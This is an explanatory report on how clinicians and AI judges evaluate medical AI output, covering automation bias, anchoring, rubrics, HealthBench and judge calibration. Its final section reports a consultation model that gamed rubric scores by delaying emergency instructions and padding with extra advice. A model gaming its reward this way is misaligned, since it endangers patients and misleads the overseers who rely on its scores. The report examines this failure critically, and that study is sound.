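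Other studies give higher figures. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites two studies on omissions, and *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which researchers added common mistakes, such as confusing left and right, to 200 radiology reports.

| Reviewers | What there was to find | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior clinicians | Hallucinations in GPT-4o text | 15.8% |
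| Clinicians with the source document alongside | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words, detectable from the text itself | 42% to 92%, mean 61.8% |
| Attending radiologists and residents | Planted mistakes in reports | 80.0% |
| Senior radiologists | Planted mistakes in reports | 89.3% |

The reviewers and the tasks both differ from row to row, so the table cannot show how much of the difference is due to experience. But the order makes sense, because a missing word or a switched side often leaves a visible flaw in the text, while a fluent made-up statement reads like a true one. A reviewer can catch it only by checking the source or by already knowing that it is false.

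### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested for it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

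| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the figures do not show how the radiologists would have done alone. If the inexperienced group would have rated half the mammograms correctly without help, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 percentage points and incorrect ones lowered it by 30. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

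In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. Fourteen of the mammograms showed cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (about ten) when reading alone, but only 39% (five to six) with the AI.

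On the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so false alarms did not have the same effect. Both changes could partly reflect a general reluctance to recall women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that readers searched less carefully. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a small difference.

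This result matters when reviewers check the sample of unflagged charts that a developer needs to estimate sensitivity. In the screening example, reviewers found 4 patients in that sample whom the model had missed, which gave an estimated sensitivity of 80%. If they had known that the model had not flagged these charts, and had overlooked half of those patients as a result, they would have found 2 and the estimate would have risen to 89%. A developer can prevent this by mixing flagged and unflagged charts and hiding the flags from reviewers.

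Wrong advice also misled doctors who had studied the weaknesses of language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

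Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the averages cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three with correct advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Some of that drop may come from missing out on good advice, since no group worked without ChatGPT. There was also no untrained group, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

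These results may not apply to expert review, because they come from junior clinicians and physicians working through written cases against the clock, whereas expert reviewers are specialists who work at leisure and know that their job is to find faults. In some studies, experience seemed to protect readers completely. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times, though each figure comes from only 30 readings.

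The screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study were doing their own specialist job, and they still missed more cancers. A specialist panel will probably catch more than 15.8% of errors, but the developer has to measure how many more.

Explanations did not correct this kind of deference in Jabbour's trial of hospital clinicians. A warning about particular cases may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights could be useful in a clinic, but in a validation study they would direct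 reviewers to errors that other models can detect and might reassure them about errors that all the models share.

### Seeing the model's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whoever gave it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested for it with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's results and could change their answers.

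The AI flagged any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Findings just above and just below 60% should look much alike on the X-ray, so a sudden jump at that threshold in how often radiologists reported findings suggests that the flag influenced the radiologists.

| AI's confidence in the finding | Reported when the AI was visible at once | Reported when radiologists answered first |
| --- | --- | --- |
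| 55% to 59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

The jump was 28 points in the first group and 15 in the second. The flag can explain little of the jump in the second group, because those radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's results. The findings above the line were probably somewhat easier to see.

Anchoring was stronger for findings that did not need urgent care. Radiologists reported 76% of these flagged findings when they saw the AI's output from the start, compared with 65% when they answered before seeing it. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start also agreed more with one another (kappa 0.55 compared with 0.49), but their accuracy was almost the same (91% and 90%). A high kappa from a panel that has seen the model's output may therefore partly reflect the model's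 influence on the panel.

The experiment cannot separate anchoring from automation bias, because the first answer always came from a machine. Separating them would require another group who saw the same suggestions but believed they came from a colleague.

In a *Nature Medicine* study of skin diagnosis, physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement, according to Columbia DBMI's summary, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

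Deferring to a model can still improve care if the model is usually right. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested 70 US physicians on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after it. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. A hospital might reasonably prefer to show the AI's analysis first, but a developer who wants to know how often the model and physicians agree needs the physicians to answer first, because answers they give after seeing the model's are not independent of it.

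Answering first also leaves a record of what the AI changed. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose after they saw the AI's analysis in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Physicians who answered first took slightly longer, 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for the others. The gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out participants who had not followed the instructions. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they answered first.

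A clinician's answers can also influence the model's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's. It did in 48% of cases when physicians had pasted their answers into the system beforehand, even though the researchers had instructed the model to disregard them, and in 3% when physicians had not. A developer who compares a language model with independent readers should therefore keep the readers' answers out of the model's prompt.

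### Knowing how the patient fared

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. It is a particular risk in expert review because developers usually take cases from past records, and a complete record includes the outcome. In the invented hip-operation example, reviewers who know that the patient had a bloodstream infection by the next morning may see the faint signs behind her sepsis alert as obvious. If she had gone home well, the same reviewers might have called the alert a nuisance.

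The trials of AI advice varied the advice but not what clinicians knew about the outcome, so they do not measure how knowing the outcome affects a reviewer's judgement. A developer could test this by giving the same charts to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and telling only one group what happened next.

The usual remedy is to cut each chart off at the moment the model produced its output. But reviewers need the later information to decide what disease the patient had, so they can work in two passes, as the memory clinic panel in Maastricht did. They first judge whether the output was reasonable given what staff knew at the time, and commit to that answer. Then they see the rest of the chart and judge whether the output was correct.

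### Long and fluent answers

Language models write well, and reviewers may give credit for the writing when they are asked to judge the medical content. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which 49 healthcare professionals rated 20 replies to patients' messages, half by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. The GPT replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but not for relevance or accuracy. A single "overall quality" score could have hidden this distinction between style and medical content.

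A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the *Nature Medicine* study of nearly 800 participants, explanations from a language model improved laypeople's diagnoses by about 13% when the AI was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more than experienced doctors did. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy among 111 novice medical students, while correct ones did not significantly raise it.

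Hiding which answers came from a machine should keep a reviewer's opinion of AI out of the score. Everett and colleagues hid whether a clinician or the AI had written each answer when physicians graded the cases. But style can give the source away. The professionals who rated the 20 replies correctly identified the source of 73% of the GPT messages and 50% of the doctors' messages, or about 61% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the source of each answer and reporting how often they were right.

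Length is another clue, and it may affect the ratings directly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Reviewers often rated the drafts as comparable to clinicians' replies or better, but the drafts were also generally longer. We cannot tell from ratings like these whether reviewers preferred the content or the length.

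Researchers can match length by asking the model for a reply about as long as the clinician's, or by comparing only pairs of similar length, but either method changes what they are testing. If the hospital plans to use the longer drafts, reviewers should also check those for errors, since a longer text has more room for them. Showing the two answers in random order is simpler and doesn't change what is being tested. It prevents any preference for the first or second answer from consistently favouring one source.

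### Reading the same case twice

Researchers often want to compare the same reviewers with and without the model, which means showing them each case twice. A washout period between the two readings gives reviewers time to forget the case. Taib and colleagues left six weeks, as did Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*.

In both studies, readers always read without the AI first. A washout period cannot remove the effect of that order, because readers may improve with practice or grow tired. In Taib and colleagues' study, remembering a cancer from the first round would have helped readers find it again, so memory probably does not explain the fall in sensitivity. If a study reports a gain from AI, memory could account for part of it. Having half of the readers start with the AI would balance out the effects of order.

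Fogliato and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning different radiologists to each workflow and shuffling the X-rays for everyone. This design needs no washout period, but chance differences between the groups add noise, especially since one had only 11 people and the other 8.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Even with these precautions, a developer does not know how many errors a particular panel overlooks. To estimate this, the developer can insert known errors into copies of real outputs and mix them with unaltered outputs, without telling the reviewers which are which. The share of planted errors that the reviewers catch is an estimate of the share of real errors that they catch.

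Suppose reviewers read 300 AI-written discharge summaries containing 50 planted errors and catch 20 of them, or 40%. They also find 6 real errors, an apparent rate of 2 per 100 summaries. The estimated number of real errors is

6 / 0.40 = 15

so about nine went unnoticed, and the rate is nearer 5 per 100. With 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 28% to 54%, which puts the estimate anywhere from 11 to 22 errors, even before allowing for chance in the 6.

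The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to see. If the real ones are half as visible, reviewers catch only 20% of them, and the 6 they found imply a total of 30. Mixing different kinds of error can also distort the result. Suppose reviewers caught 16 of 25 planted left-right mistakes (64%) and 4 of 25 planted omissions (16%). The overall rate is still 40%, but if the 6 real errors were 3 of each kind, the estimate becomes 3 / 0.64 + 3 / 0.16, or about 23 errors instead of 15. Developers should therefore plant the kinds of error that the model actually makes and calculate a detection rate for each.

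*Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* describes a careful way to make planted errors realistic. A radiology resident put errors into 100 reports based on real ones, and board-certified radiologists then decided together which errors to keep. They kept 397, and another 20 reports were left without errors. Error-free outputs are needed to measure how often reviewers object to something that is correct. A developer could also plant errors that the same model made in an earlier version or pilot, as long as they were found by some means other than clinician review, because errors that clinicians had already spotted would tend to be the easy ones.

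The number of planted errors can change how reviewers behave. Those 397 errors average about four per faulty report, and reviewers who find a mistake on nearly every page will probably look harder than they would in ordinary use. Planting 50 errors among 1,000 summaries instead of 300 would make them less conspicuous, but reviewers would have more than three times as much to read.

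## Grading written answers with rubrics and AI judges

An ordinary AI-written discharge summary has no list of known errors to check against, unlike one in which a developer has planted errors. It also has no single correct version, because two doctors who saw the same patient would write different notes, and both could be good. Software can measure how closely the wording matches a doctor's note, but a close match can still be wrong, since "chest pain" and "no chest pain" differ by only one word. Clinicians therefore have to read and grade the summaries.

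### Four ways to grade one discharge note

In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman goes home after treatment for a blood clot in her lung. Her doctor prescribes a blood thinner and tells her to go to an emergency department if her stools turn black or she hits her head, because she could be bleeding internally. A language model writes the discharge note from a recording of the conversation. The note gives the right diagnosis, drug, dose and appointment in short, plain sentences but leaves out the warning.

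On a rating scale, a clinician scores the note from 1 to 6 on several dimensions, such as accuracy, completeness, clarity and brevity. A reviewer who notices the omission might give 6, 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5.25, while one who misses it would give 6 throughout. The note's most dangerous fault lowers its average by three quarters of a point, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell whether the note lost points for a missing warning or for clumsy prose.

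A rubric replaces these scores with written yes-or-no criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. Suppose we compare the first note with a second one that includes the warning but has other faults.

| Criterion | Points | Note without the warning | Note with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the diagnosis | 5 | met | not met |
| Gives the drug, dose and duration | 8 | met | met |
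| Gives the follow-up appointment | 4 | met | not met |
| Uses words the patient will understand | 3 | met | not met |
| Says which signs of bleeding need emergency care | 10 | not met | met |
| Includes something nobody said | −10 | not met | not met |
| Score out of 30 | | 20 (67%) | 18 (60%) |

The more dangerous note scores higher because its points for the diagnosis, appointment and wording make up for the missing warning. A developer can prevent this by failing any note that lacks the warning. Requiring a minimum total score is less effective. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10, but an answer could meet 29 and still miss the most important one. Rubrics also cover only what their writers thought of. If the writers had left out the criterion about bleeding, the first note would score 20 out of 20.

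In a paired comparison, the clinician reads two notes and picks the better one. Reviewers don't have to decide what a score of 4 means, and a strict reviewer and a lenient one can still make the same choice. But one note wins even if both omit a needed warning, so the comparison can't establish whether either is safe.

### Marking errors and grading their harm

Clinicians can also check a note sentence by sentence and record the errors. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for AI-written consultation notes. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes software that writes such notes. They ran 18 experiments, most of which varied the instructions given to GPT-4. Each experiment produced notes for 25 mock consultations with a general practitioner.

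Fifty doctors marked the notes, with two doctors marking each one. They recorded a hallucination when the transcript did not support a sentence in the note, and an omission when a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript was missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
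| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

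The framework also sorts errors by type. Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications, 30% contradicted a relevant fact, 17% mixed up unrelated topics and 10% gave a cause that nobody had mentioned. Omissions can concern the current illness, the patient's history, or the explanations and plan.

The harm grading comes from safety rules for medical devices. Reviewers rate how bad the consequences of an error could be, from "minor" to "catastrophic", and how likely the error is, from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). A grid combines the two ratings into a risk level.

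The missing bleeding warning is a major omission from the plan because the woman might stay at home while bleeding. The worst consequence is one patient's death, which is also "major" under the framework because "catastrophic" applies only to harm to several patients. If 3 of 25 notes lacked such a warning, the rate would be 12% and the likelihood "medium".

This likelihood is how often the error appears in the notes, and few of the affected patients would bleed. A batch of 25 notes is also too small to show that an error is rare. One of the best sets of instructions produced no major omissions in its 25 notes, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, up to 11% of notes could still contain one.

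### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, grades answers with rubrics. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader.

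HealthBench no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares models on medical tests, ran eight models on HealthBench but left the test out of its ranking because their scores were too close together.

OpenAI released a harder version, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. Its 525 cases cover advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, reports that three or more physicians checked every example. Criteria are worth between −10 and 10 points, and long answers lose points. OpenAI also had physicians answer the questions in their own specialty, with unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4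 in OpenAI's product for clinicians.

The physicians could have scored 43.7 without getting most answers wrong, because the cases over-represent difficult questions and a short, correct answer can lose points for every listed item it leaves out.

Approval rates can give a very different impression of the same product. Before ChatGPT for Clinicians was released, clinicians tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. These conversations were probably easier than the benchmark's cases, and a clinician can approve a response that lacks half the items on a rubric. The remaining 0.4% also includes only the responses in which reviewers noticed a fault. If they caught 40% of the faulty responses, the real share would be 1%.

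A total score can hide large differences between models. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* used a language model to sort the HealthBench Professional cases by topic and reported results for ten leading models. On questions about safety and ethics, scores ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra, but DeepSeek's model scored 61.4 on communication with patients. The models were typically weakest on criteria about asking for missing information, where the median pass rate was 66%, compared with 72% for medical accuracy.

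### How far clinicians agree about text

In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) tested two AI tools that question patients about their symptoms and advise them how urgently they need care. One tool relied on a language model throughout, while the other used a statistical model to judge urgency and asked mostly preset questions. Two critical care clinicians scored both tools' output for 40 cases from 1 to 6 on 13 dimensions.

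| | Language model throughout | Statistical model and preset questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians gave identical scores | 67.9% | 48.7% |
| Scores within one point | 98.5% | 88.8% |
| Average score | 5.75 | 4.63 |

The clinicians agreed more often about the first tool, but they also gave it nearly full marks, which makes agreement by chance more likely. If each clinician had scored at random, giving a 6 for 80% of ratings, a 5 for 15% and a 4 for 5%, the average would have been 5.75 and the two clinicians' scores would still have matched 66.5% of the time. The actual spread of scores may have been different.

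The clinicians reconsidered a rating only if their scores were at least three points apart, which happened in 21 of 1,040 ratings. The researchers averaged the rest. The published percentages imply that about 45 other pairs of scores differed by two points. If one clinician gives a note 6 for completeness and the other gives it 4 because a warning is missing, the average is 5, and readers can't tell from that score that one of them found an omission.

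Even so, the critical care clinicians scored the first tool higher on all 13 dimensions, and two emergency physicians who reviewed the cases later also preferred it. The critical care clinicians knew which tool had produced each text, which may have widened the gap. They also rated the first tool's text as clearer, although the second tool's text scored better on a standard readability formula.

Disagreement between raters matters more when the difference under study is small. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a package of ready-made research procedures improved AI-written analyses that looked for gene patterns predicting which lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The researchers worked for the company behind the package. Two blinded experts rated 21 outputs on a seven-point scale. Outputs made with the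 package scored 0.39 points higher on average, but the two experts' ratings of the same output differed by an average of 0.67 points.

Random disagreement averages out over enough outputs. If the package's true effect was 0.39 points and other outputs varied as much as these, about 30 outputs with the package and 30 without would give an 80% chance of detecting it. But the experts showed no sign of agreeing on which outputs were better, so they may not have been measuring the same quality, a problem that a larger sample would not fix.

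### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

The largest body of evidence on this kind of disagreement comes from HealthBench, where physicians graded some of the responses by hand. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had two physicians judging the same response on the same criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time, so kappa is a little under 0.4.

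Very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being consistently stricter or more lenient than others. Which physician gave the verdict explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad responses, because the analysis had no separate term for the response, though Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of it as noise in judgement. The disagreement rate implies that roughly 60 of the 82 points are disagreement between physicians.

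They also compared disagreement across kinds of question, using labels that other physicians had agreed on.

| Question | Physicians disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, medical uncertainty made almost no difference to how much physicians disagreed, perhaps because they find it easy to agree that a response should admit that the evidence is unclear. They disagreed much more when they had to guess at facts about the patient, so developers can reduce some disagreement by writing fuller cases. Most of it would remain, since the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

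No physician graded the same case twice, so there is no way to tell from the data whether a grade reflects a lapse of attention or a settled opinion. Lapses may be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies with hard-to-classify abnormal cells repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Errors and defensible differences

A developer should settle some disagreements between clinicians and preserve others. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) base this distinction on the criterion being graded. If two clinicians disagree about whether a note includes the emergency instruction, one of them has made a mistake, but competent clinicians can differ on whether a note is complete enough. The HealthBench findings suggest that vague criteria and missing information also cause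 disagreement.

| Why reviewers differ | Example from the discharge note | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One made a mistake | One physician did not notice that the warning was missing | Check the recording and correct the grade |
| The criterion is vague | The note says "bleeding advice given", and they differ over whether this counts as a warning | Rewrite the criterion and grade again |
| The case lacks information | They differ over whether the note should instruct a carer, because nobody recorded whether she lives alone | Add the information or remove the case |
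| Both views are defensible | They differ over whether two lines of medical history are enough | Keep both grades and report the split |

To find out which cause applies, a developer can ask each reviewer to point to the passage that led to their grade, then show the reviewers each other's evidence. If one says "I missed that," the disagreement came from a mistake. If both keep their grades and can explain why, the disagreement is probably defensible, and a third person's vote would hide it.

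A system's measured accuracy can depend on whose judgement is used as the reference. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an AI auditor that flagged possible problems in 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists, working from the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful, so the auditor's accuracy depended on which urologist's judgement counted as correct.

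### Calibrating an AI judge

An AI judge is a model that grades another model's output against stated criteria. Developers use AI judges because clinicians cannot read every output. One vendor's software alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 28 studies that used AI judges for processing clinical text, 21 of them about documentation.

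A careful calibration, along the lines that Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend, has five steps:

1. Several clinicians grade the same sample of notes with the same rubric, without seeing one another's grades or the judge's.
2. The team corrects the mistakes among these grades and keeps the defensible differences.
3. It uses part of the sample to write the judge's instructions and choose example gradings.
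4. It fixes the model version, instructions and rubric, and runs the judge on the rest of the sample.
5. It compares the judge with the clinicians on each criterion, against thresholds set in advance.

The fourth step matters because small changes can greatly affect the results. In *One note in three*, the study of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If the vendor updates the underlying model, the team needs to test the judge again.

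Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. Thirteen of the studies involved no validation by human experts, and the others used a median of three experts.

### How high agreement can hide missed failures

A judge can agree with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes and share none of their "unsafe" ratings, like the two physicians in the kappa example. In a version from Abou Mrad and colleagues, the judge rates as safe five notes that the clinicians consider unsafe. It has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only five.

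Two judges with the same agreement can also be very different. Suppose 5 of 100 notes are unsafe.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe notes caught | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safe notes wrongly flagged | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 95% | 95% |

Suppose a sample contains five unsafe notes. An AI judge that passes every note is useless, while one that flags ten notes for a clinician to review, including all five unsafe ones, catches every problem. A team should therefore publish, for each criterion, the number of unsafe notes in its sample and the number the judge caught. The sample also needs enough unsafe notes to estimate the detection rate precisely. With 50 unsafe notes, a detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, but if 5% of notes are unsafe, clinicians would have to read about 1,000 to find 50.

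### Where judges fall short

Some AI judges are more lenient than clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations, so that a safe reply would recognise that something was missing. Four judges from different companies graded the replies of four models. On a blinded sample of 50 replies, the judges credited between 66% and 84% with handling the gap properly, while two independent clinicians credited 52% and 70%. The judges also somewhat favoured models from their own company, enough to change which model looked safest. However, 14 of the 33 shortened prompts in the sample could still be answered despite the deletion.

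Other judges are stricter. Heerschap and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score the same outputs as their clinicians. Both preferred the same tool, but GPT-5.2 gave it an average of 4.54 and the clinicians gave it 5.75. Their scores for individual cases were only weakly correlated, at about 0.19 on average. A developer therefore cannot assume that a judge errs in a particular direction and adjust for it. The judge agreed more closely with the clinicians when it was also given versions of the output that they had corrected. For the advice on urgency, the correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.73. But the same two clinicians had supplied both the corrections and the scores, so the judge had been given what they thought the answer should be.

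AI judges are particularly poor at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight judge designs on intact notes and on copies with one fact removed. The judges distinguished the intact notes from the copies little better than chance, although they detected added or altered facts well. They did somewhat better when they checked each fact in the transcript against the note in turn. A judge that reads only the discharge note finds no error, because every sentence in it is true.

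Two other studies found the same weakness in judgements of completeness. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), judges' completeness ratings correlated with clinicians' at only about 0.12, compared with 0.34 to 0.39 for their ratings of whether an answer gave specific ages and sequences of events. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), judges distinguished complete from incomplete answers to patients at close to chance. Even when a judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they rarely named the same omission, so some of the agreement was accidental.

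Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of decision support for pediatricians in which AI judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale. When asked for a pass or fail, however, the judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A panel of several models did no better than the best single judge, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. A consensus among AI judges may therefore only mean that they share the same mistake.

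### Where judges match clinicians

AI judges do better on narrow questions with a reference answer. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to decide whether models' answers about patients' records matched clinicians' answers. Two physicians checked 100 of these verdicts, one applying a strict standard and the other a lenient one. The judge agreed almost perfectly with the strict physician (kappa = 0.957).

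In the same study, three physicians and a Claude model each sorted 50 questions by the number of reasoning steps they required. Claude's agreement with the physicians' majority had a kappa of 0.916, while the physicians' agreement with one another averaged 0.487. This comparison favors Claude, because a majority cancels out some of its members' individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single physician. A fairer test would compare each physician with the majority of the others. The result also did not carry over to GPT-4o, which reached only 0.311 against the same majority. Because the task was sorting questions, the result may not apply to grading answers.

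Studies usually find that AI judges agree with clinicians on open-ended answers about as often as clinicians agree with each other, as GPT-4.1 did on HealthBench. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two people and an AI judge graded 100 answers to public health questions. The judge's overall agreement with one of the reviewers was about the same as the reviewers' agreement with each other (kappa about 0.55). But neither the reviewers nor the judge could grade factual consistency reliably, so the researchers left it out of their later analysis, although they considered it critical for public health.

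Clinicians often disagree with each other, so matching them is a low standard for an AI judge. An average can also hide the criteria on which a judge fails. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five AI judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria. A hospital could reasonably use such a judge for those criteria and keep clinicians for the rest.

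Fixed rules can grade some answers without a judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, used such rules to score nine models on 2,005 cancer-treatment decisions and sort their failures into 14 types. One type is "unsafe overreach", when a model commits to a treatment but should have asked for more information. Two oncologists checked 225 of the verdicts and largely agreed with them (weighted kappas of 0.94 and 0.79). Two of the models made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the others without scoring higher overall. Fixed rules work here because the models had to answer in a set format, and discharge notes have no such format.

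### When the judge's scores choose the model

Once a team uses a judge's scores to choose between versions of a system, the kinds of errors the judge tends to miss start to affect patients' notes. Suppose a team tries two sets of instructions for its note-writing software on 1,000 consultations, and the judge catches 90% of made-up statements but only 10% of missing warnings.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
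| --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up statements | 40 | 10 |
| Missing warnings | 20 | 60 |
| True number of errors | 60 | 70 |
| Errors the judge finds | 38 | 15 |

The team chooses version 2, which appears to have cut errors by more than half. But it makes more errors than version 1, and three times as many patients go home without a warning. Repeating the process over dozens of versions gives the team more chances to find one whose errors the judge misses.

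Training a model on the scores applies the same pressure many thousands of times. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a medical consultation model that was rewarded for its total rubric points. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. The discharge-note rubric has the same flaw, because ten points for a warning count the same as ten points for anything else.

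In another cited study, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one rated its answers as less factually correct. A third study tested an instruction meant to make models less overconfident. Unsafe overconfidence fell by 24.7 percentage points when scored by the original judge, but by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another company. The instruction also lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. None of these studies measured harm to patients.

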